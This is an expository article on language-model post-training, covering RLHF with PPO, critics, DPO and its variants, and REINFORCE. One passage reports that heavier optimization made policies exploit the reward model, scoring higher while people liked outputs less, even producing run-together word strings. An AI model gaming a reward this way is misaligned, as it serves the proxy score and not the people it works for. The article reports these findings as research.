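# Simpler methods that replaced complex machinery in language-model post-training

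## The pipeline that the simpler methods replaced

Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant or a problem solver. Pretraining teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. A pretrained model may answer a question or may continue it with more questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts all training after pretraining as post-training. Post-training includes learning to imitate good answers, learning from people's choices between answers and, more recently, learning from problems whose answers a program can check.

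For some years the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. Mature versions of RLHF kept four large networks in memory and generated new text throughout training. From 2023 on, many developers replaced large parts of it with simpler methods. The savings and possible losses from these methods depend on what each part of RLHF did.

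### Demonstrations, comparisons, reinforcement

The method took shape in three papers from OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue text in a chosen style and to summarize articles. They needed only 5,000 human judgments for style, but with 60,000 for summaries they still got what they called "smart copiers", models that copied whole sentences from the source. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues concentrated on Reddit posts, worked much more closely with their labelers, and trained models whose summaries people preferred to the ones the posters had written. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a wide range of instructions to produce InstructGPT.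 Labelers preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

The InstructGPT recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. Labelers supply good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the pretrained model trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. (Ziegler and colleagues skipped this for summarization and started the reinforcement learning from the pretrained model itself.)

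Then comes the reward model. Labelers rank between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and every ranking breaks up into pairs. The reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that yields a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. To get from numbers to choices, all three papers use some version of what statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

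$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the choices people made. Only differences between scores matter, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, and Ouyang and colleagues used this to set the average score of the human demonstrations to zero. Comparisons were collected because people had trouble giving consistent absolute grades, as Ziegler and colleagues found.

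The resulting scores are a rough guide to labelers' preferences. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training group about 70% of the time, slightly less often than the labelers agreed with one another (about 73%).

In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes its own answers to about 31,000 further prompts, and training raises their scores. If the score were the whole objective, the policy could wander off to any text that happened to score well. So the objective includes a penalty:

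$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For one sampled response, the penalty is $\beta \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which grows as the policy's probability for that response rises relative to the reference model's. Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, and Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training in some experiments to keep the divergence near a target.

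According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its responses close to the text on which the reward model was trained. To test the effect of weakening the penalty, they trained a range of policies and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimization helped, but with more of it, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries it scored higher were the ones people liked less. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, found the same problem in two runs of a one-billion-parameter model. Both runs reached a higher value of the objective than the healthy runs, even with the penalty included, while producing strings of words with no spaces between them.

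### PPO, and how it assigns credit

The pipeline's optimizer is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample behavior, estimate how much better each action turned out than expected (its advantage, $A_t$), and shift probability toward actions with a positive advantage. In a language model, each token is an action.

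Sampling is expensive, so one would like to make several updates from the same batch. The trouble is that after one update the samples come from a policy that no longer exists, and further steps on them often change the policy far too much. PPO limits this with a clipped objective:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

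The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token has a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.20, the ratio reaches 1.2 when updates raise the probability to 0.24, and raising it further does not increase the objective. The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If a token with a negative advantage has become more probable, with a ratio of 1.3, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the gradient is nonzero and pushes the probability back down.

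Clipping discourages each round of updates from moving the policy far from the one that produced the current batch, while the KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from the reference model over the whole run.

The original PPO paper gives strong evidence for clipping, but in a setting very different from language-model training. On seven robot-control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. The same algorithm with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, because it did much worse than random on one task. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained from scratch. These experiments do not settle whether a large pretrained language model needs the same protection.

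That leaves the advantage. The reward model gives one score for a whole response, and PPO needs an estimate for every token. This is the critic's job. The critic is a network that reads a partial response and predicts the total reward still to come, $V(s_t)$. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine its predictions with the actual rewards $R_t$ like this:

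$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Each $\delta_t$ measures surprise as the reward at this token plus the new forecast minus the old forecast. The OpenAI language work sets the discount $\gamma$ to 1, so $\lambda$ alone determines how much later surprises count toward earlier tokens. In a made-up example, a three-token response earns 4.5 at its last token and nothing before (ignoring the KL penalty).

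| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's forecast before the token | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Advantage with λ = 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage with λ = 0.95 | 2.38 | 1.98 | 0.5 |
| Advantage with λ = 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

With $\lambda = 0$ the second token gets most of the credit, because the forecast jumped there. This estimate has little noise, but if the critic's forecasts are wrong the updates are biased, and collecting more samples does not remove the bias. With $\lambda = 1$ each token gets the final outcome minus the forecast at that point. This estimate is correct on average however bad the critic is, but it is noisy, because chance variation later in the response affects the credit for the early tokens.

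Stiennon and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.95$. This is a compromise for their summaries of at most 48 tokens, because a surprise at the last token still reaches the first with about 9% of its weight. Over a thousand tokens, practically none of that weight would reach the first token, and the early tokens would depend almost entirely on the critic's forecasts. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic only supplies a baseline to subtract, and there are substitutes that can do this with less compute.

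### One step on one prompt

*ReaL* (2024), a paper on a system for running RLHF efficiently, breaks a PPO iteration into six calls to four networks. The prompt might be, for example, a Reddit post that the model has to summarize.

1. The policy generates a summary one token at a time, up to an end-of-text marker, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model reads the post and the finished summary and returns a score. In an example that Huang and colleagues print, the score is 4.5.
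3. The reference model reads the same text and returns its own probability for each token. The program takes the log of the ratio between the two probabilities, multiplies it by $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the reward. Each token now carries a small KL term, and the last one carries the score as well.
4. The critic reads the text and predicts the remaining reward at every token. From these forecasts and the rewards, the program computes the advantages.
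5. Training updates the policy with the clipped objective.
6. Training updates the critic, shrinking the squared error between its forecasts and the returns that followed.

Training updates the policy and the critic, while the reward model and the reference model stay fixed. In practice, each step processes many prompts at once. Ouyang and colleagues used batches of 512, split into eight smaller batches, and Stiennon and colleagues made four passes over each batch. The updated policy then generates a new batch of responses, and the cycle repeats.

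The critic became a full network of its own only in the second paper. Stiennon and colleagues changed the 2019 method by separating the critic from the policy, because early critic updates could damage the pretrained policy when the two shared parameters. They started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which is sensible because a trained critic behaves, as Huang and colleagues put it, like a reward model that works token by token.

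### What four networks cost

A parameter being trained takes much more memory than a frozen one. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, counts 16 bytes for each trained parameter: 2 for the weight in 16-bit precision, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) splits those 12 into 4 for a 32-bit master copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight. For a pipeline in which each network has 7 billion parameters, the memory requirements are as follows.

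| Network | Does training change it? | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | yes | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | yes | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | no | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | no | 2 | 14 GB |

That makes 224 GB for the trained pair plus 28 GB for the frozen pair, or 252 GB, more than three 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. This total assumes four networks of equal size with no shared weights, mixed-precision training of every parameter with Adam, and everything kept in GPU memory. It excludes activations, which are intermediate results kept for the backward pass, and the cache of keys and values that a transformer stores for each token while generating. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) derives the peak size of that cache. The cache grows in proportion to the number of responses generated at once, so generating fewer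 at a time saves memory but is slower.

The critic takes up 44% of the 252 GB, while the reward and reference models together take up 11%. Anyone short of memory would therefore consider removing the critic first, but this assumes that the models are all the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and critic for policies of every size. With the same byte counts per parameter, the critic for their 175-billion-parameter policy would need 96 GB out of roughly 3,260, so dropping it would have saved only about 3% of the memory.

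The critic also adds to training time. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) timed PPO on a 4-billion-parameter model with eight A100 GPUs. The median step took 582 seconds, including 181 for generating responses, 160 for updating the policy and 151 for updating the critic. They trained the model on mathematics problems, used a program to check the answers and applied no KL penalty, so the run needed neither a reward model nor a reference model.

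### Why practitioners found it hard

The most obvious complaint about the pipeline was how much compute and memory it needed. Stiennon and colleagues reported using about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement learning of their 6.7-billion-parameter model, even though its outputs were short. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) compared ways to reduce PPO's memory use but excluded full fine-tuning because of its "extreme cost". Its experiments used LoRA, which trains small added matrices rather than the full model. Huang and colleagues moved the reference and reward models to CPU memory to fit their 6.9-billion-parameter runs in GPU memory.

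Tuning added to the computation required, since each failed attempt meant another training run. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) describe repeated failures, sensitivity to hyperparameters and the difficulty of coordinating four models. They write that the resources needed for trial and error kept researchers from attempting the reinforcement-learning stage. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that training 175-billion-parameter reward models was unstable, which made them poor starting points for a critic. This is part of why they used reward models with 6 billion parameters.

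Much of the difficulty lay in implementation details that the equations leave out. Huang and colleagues listed more than 20 of them when they set out to reproduce the 2020 summarization work. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, has to be disabled, because otherwise the same token gets a different probability on each pass and both the KL penalty and PPO's ratio become unreliable. The end-of-text marker must differ from the padding token, or the model may never learn to stop. A response without an end marker needs a fixed score of −1, since the reward model's output is meaningful only at that marker. Mistakes in these details tend to make the model somewhat worse rather than crash the training run.

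Sampling during training adds more work. Before every round of updates, PPO has to generate new text one token at a time and then run the other networks over it, whereas supervised training reads a fixed dataset. Stiennon and colleagues used a million sampled episodes, and Ouyang and colleagues used 256,000. Huang and colleagues cite this sampling and the need to keep three or four models in memory as the reason researchers looked for methods without reinforcement learning.

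Despite these problems, Huang and colleagues reproduced the pipeline with one learning rate for all three stages, and a GPT judge preferred their best 6.9-billion-parameter model to human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time. The cause of the instability is also less clear than the complaints suggest. Zheng and colleagues concluded that constraints on the policy were the key to stable training. Li and colleagues' early runs broke down in the way PPO's detractors describe, but they traced the problem to the updates. It lessened when they took a single gradient step per batch, even though they kept the critic. If they are right, removing the critic saves memory and time but may not be what makes training stable.

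Among the simpler methods, direct preference optimization removes the separate reward model, the critic and the sampling loop. Critic-free policy gradients such as RLOO and GRPO remove the critic but keep the sampling. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning removes the critic and the policy-gradient update, and trains the model on its own best samples as though people had written them.

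## How direct preference optimization removes the reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same comparisons and the same KL-penalized objective as RLHF. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) solved that objective analytically and used the solution to turn the reward model's training loss into a loss for training the policy itself. Training then adjusts the policy's probabilities for pairs of answers from a fixed dataset.

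### From the objective to a classification loss

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL penalty gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big),$$

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

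The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the partition function $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7 when $\beta=1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$.

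This formula is older than DPO, but it is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{225}$ different 48-token summaries.

Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Given the optimal policy, one can therefore recover the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt, both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it:

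$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

The method depends on this cancellation. If $Z(x)$ had stayed, every training step would have had to estimate a sum over all responses, probably by generating text, which would have brought back the sampling loop. With $Z(x)$ gone, the probability of a human choice depends on only four numbers, the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for each of the two responses. The cancellation uses the same freedom that let the InstructGPT team shift all their reward scores by a constant. It loses no generality, because among all the reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant, exactly one has the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. But $Z(x)$ cancels only if both responses answer the same prompt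 and choices depend only on reward differences, so it would remain if people rated single responses.

What remains is to replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and maximize the probability of the choices that people made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

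This is the reward model's loss from the old pipeline, with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of a separate network's score. Its gradient for one pair is

$$-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\;\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

A gradient descent step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front of the bracket is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to preferring the rejected response, so pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor can cause the model to degenerate.

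In the earlier example of four 7-billion-parameter networks, DPO keeps only the policy (112 GB) and the reference model (14 GB), which together take half of the original 252 GB. Because the dataset and the reference model are both fixed, a single pass before training can compute and store the reference probabilities and free the reference model's 14 GB.

### What the loss rewards

The table shows one preference pair at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, and in two possible later states, with $\beta=0.1$. Each log-ratio is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for a whole response, and the margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios.

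| | Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| State A | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| State B | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |

State A is the result we would hope for, with the chosen response about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected response's probability down by nearly two thirds. In state B, the chosen response's probability has fallen by nearly two thirds, yet the loss is lower than in state A because the rejected response's probability has fallen much further. This can happen because the formula has no separate term for the chosen response's probability.

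A low loss also doesn't mean that the model makes the chosen response more likely than the rejected one. If the reference model made the rejected response $e^{10}$ times as likely as the chosen one, state A would still leave it $e^{7}$ times as likely. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

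The derivation is algebraically sound, but minimizing this loss gives the same policy as RLHF only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent the optimal policy, and the comparisons cover the responses that matter.

### When no set of scores fits the choices

Suppose 73% of people prefer answer A to B, and 73% prefer B to C. In the Bradley–Terry model, each of these preferences corresponds to a one-point difference in score, so A must score two points above C, and 88% of people must prefer A to C. If only 73% do, the ranking A, B, C is still consistent, but no three scores reproduce all three percentages. If 73% instead prefer C to A, the preferences form a cycle. In that case, if the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and DPO leaves the three answers as likely relative to one another as they were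 in the reference model.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of failure by adding up the log-odds around a triangle of responses. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when Bradley–Terry scores exist. In the consistent example above it is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and in the cycle it is 3. They square the sum and average it over triangles to get what they call the triangle-curl. They prove that DPO's excess loss is at most the sum of a term that shrinks as the network grows and a term that depends on the triangle-curl, which a larger network does not reduce. Under some boundedness assumptions, they also prove a lower limit on the excess loss proportional to the triangle-curl, so a bigger model does not solve the problem.

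This limitation of DPO is a poor reason to return to RLHF, because RLHF's usual reward model also assigns each response a single score and has the same defect.

### When the network cannot represent the optimal policy

The derivation assumes the policy can take any probability distribution over responses. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines the consequences for DPO. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters can match the truth. DPO can only fit rewards of the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. If the true reward is not among them, DPO picks the one whose predicted choices come closest to the real ones, weighting each pair of responses by how often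 it appears in the dataset.

In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each answer has a probability of one third and the average reward is 1. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the answers worth 1 and 0. People usually prefer the answer worth 1, and DPO can fit this preference only by raising $\theta$, which makes the best answer less likely. At $\theta=0.2$, the probabilities are 40%, 27% and 33%, and the average reward has dropped to 0.94. RLHF with a correct reward model would lower $\theta$, raising the average reward to 1.07 at $\theta=-0.2$. DPO would also lower $\theta$ if most of the comparisons were between the answers worth 1 and 2.

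In the example, the effect occurs even with unlimited data, choices that follow Bradley–Terry exactly and perfect optimization. But the proof assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, and a one-parameter policy is an extreme case. The example doesn't show how much damage the effect does in a model with billions of parameters.

Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence from their fix, AuxDPO, which gives every response in the dataset an extra trainable number that can absorb the part of the reward the policy cannot express. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained with AuxDPO on a general preference dataset, correctly answered 39% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam, compared with 27% after ordinary DPO. The result fits their account, but the extra numbers might also help by absorbing noisy labels.

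RLHF's reward model may also be too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods in all four cases, assuming Bradley–Terry preferences, unlimited data and exact optimization.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Which method ends with the better policy? |
|---|---|---|
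| Yes | Yes | Neither; both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and strictly better in some cases |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | It depends; they tie if the two networks can express the same rewards |

InstructGPT, for example, used a reward model with much less capacity than its policy. When only the policy is too limited, collecting new comparisons during DPO training may not close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to do so.

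Shi and colleagues also found that learning a separate reward model can require far less data than DPO. They constructed a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model that exploits this has an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these are roughly $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. They chose the task to bring out this difference, so the result doesn't show that a separate reward model usually needs less data.

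### Where the lost probability goes

In state B of the table, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, so at least one other response became more likely. This can happen because one pair constrains only the difference between the implicit rewards of its two responses. Enough comparisons, and a network able to fit them, would also determine the probabilities of the other responses, but a typical dataset has only two responses per prompt.

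Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the chosen responses become less likely on average even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In their simplest experiments, they trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. When they taught Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely.

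This happens because a language model represents each token as a vector, and a DPO step raises the scores of tokens whose vectors point along the difference between the chosen token's vector and the rejected one's. When "No" is chosen over "Never", the subtraction removes much of the meaning they share. The remaining vector can point toward words that are unrelated to "No", or even mean the opposite.

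For longer responses, the similarity of the model's internal states matters as well. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts the tokens of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

They sorted a large preference dataset by this score and trained separate models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

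The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model refuse fewer unsafe requests even when it is used to increase refusals. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers per request, and trained the models on these pairs with DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the models were learning to prefer one refusal to another, much like "No" to "Never". Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding an ordinary next-token loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than the filtering did.

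Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that much displacement is benign. The risk is mainly in training a model that already behaves fairly well on pairs of its own similar answers, which repeated rounds of DPO can easily produce.

Missing coverage affects RLHF too, since the same pairs provide no direct evidence about how a reward model should score other responses. But RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, so it penalizes drift toward an unusual response as soon as the policy starts producing it. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, cite a proof by Song and colleagues that DPO therefore needs broader data than online methods. Broad coverage is not enough by itself, though. In Gopalan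 and colleagues' example, the reference model gives each of three answers a probability of one third, and DPO still goes wrong.

### Why fresh samples can help

Swamy and colleagues asked why online training, on fresh samples from the current policy, usually beats offline training on a fixed dataset, when theory suggests it should have no advantage. They proved that RLHF and DPO give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, the optimal policy is attainable, and optimization is exact. Information theory supports the same conclusion. In standard RLHF, all of the reward model's information about people's preferences comes from the original comparisons, so its scores for fresh samples cannot add any.

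To look for the cause, they trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. The offline runs used human comparisons. For the online runs, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post, and paired the summaries it scored highest and lowest. With the same starting model, hyperparameters and number of gradient steps, the online runs had higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4o. The gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of preference data. A round of online training even improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without new human judgments.

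So the benefit came from combining a separate reward model with fresh samples, both of which DPO had removed, rather than from PPO.

Several explanations did badly in further tests. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result, though it should have helped if the extra samples simply made optimization easier. The advantage also remained when all the comparisons came from a single model's outputs, which is evidence against the idea that reward models do better because they make better use of varied data. But ordinary reward models did predict held-out preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, even with the same data and starting point.

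Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model only has to score the finished text. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so learning it means learning which token should come next at every point, which is as hard as learning to write. If a simple rule for judging summaries exists, a reward model can learn it from less data, and online training then searches only among policies that score well under some simple rule.

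This explanation predicts that online training's advantage should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. On two-word summaries, online training added about one percentage point. It added nothing when summaries were scored by ROUGE-L. That score measures word overlap with a particular human summary, so an accurate judge would practically need to know that summary already. The two-word test is weaker evidence because such short answers may leave any method little room to improve. The ROUGE-L test did leave room, since another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly. These results come from one task and one family of fairly small models, and the researchers say only that they found the least evidence against this explanation.

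### What the main variants drop

Identity preference optimization (IPO) drops the Bradley–Terry assumption. If one answer always wins, Bradley–Terry implies an infinite reward gap, and DPO can keep widening the margin however large $\beta$ is. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), this overfitting, which weakens the effect of the KL penalty, motivated IPO. IPO maximizes the probability of winning a comparison instead of its log-odds, according to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). Its loss is a squared error that pulls the difference between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ serves the same purpose as $\beta$.

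With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, which equals the difference in state B. IPO's loss there is therefore zero, even though the chosen response has become less likely, so IPO limits the margin without preventing displacement. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) adds that if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than the target, a policy with zero IPO loss still favors that response.

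*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces preference pairs with single responses labeled good or bad. Since there is no second response whose log-ratio can be subtracted, the loss compares the response's log-ratio with an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The loss flattens out for responses with very high or very low implicit rewards, so they have little influence on training. This limits the harm from mislabeled examples, but it can also cause training to ignore hard examples that matter.

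SimPO drops the reference model. Meng and colleagues replace the log-ratio with the response's average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant, and require the chosen response's score to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin. Without a reference model, the method is no longer tied to the KL-penalized objective, so the argument that it is equivalent to RLHF no longer applies. Meng and colleagues report that the policy still stayed close to its starting point, which they attribute to small learning rates, varied data and the robustness of large models.

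*ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) drops the reference model and the separate supervised stage before preference training. Hong and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning a model only on chosen responses also made the rejected ones more likely, since nothing in the next-token loss penalizes them. ORPO therefore adds a second term to that loss, which raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage.

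## Why the critic can be dropped, and what training only on successes amounts to

RLOO, GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning keep PPO's sampling but drop its critic. A policy gradient is correct on average even without a critic to predict the reward. A critic can make the gradient less noisy, but so can comparing each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt.

### The REINFORCE gradient

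Take one prompt $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for response $y$. Training should raise the average reward,

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it or its gradient directly. But $\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\sum_y \pi_\theta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

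The last expression is an average over the model's own samples, so a program can estimate it from a few responses. For each response, the program finds the change in parameters that would make the response more likely and multiplies that change by the reward. This method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. It doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the reward can come from a reward model, a person or a unit test.

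Rewards are often all positive, and then REINFORCE pushes up every response it samples, good or bad. The good ones win only because they get larger pushes. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward fixes this, and Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his course on post-training, gives a short proof that it does not change the gradient on average. If $b$ does not depend on which response the model sampled, the subtracted part is

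$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so the changes in them sum to zero. (The same identity takes care of the KL penalty. With the penalty inside $R$, the reward does depend on $\theta$, but differentiating it only adds a multiple of $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$, which is zero.)

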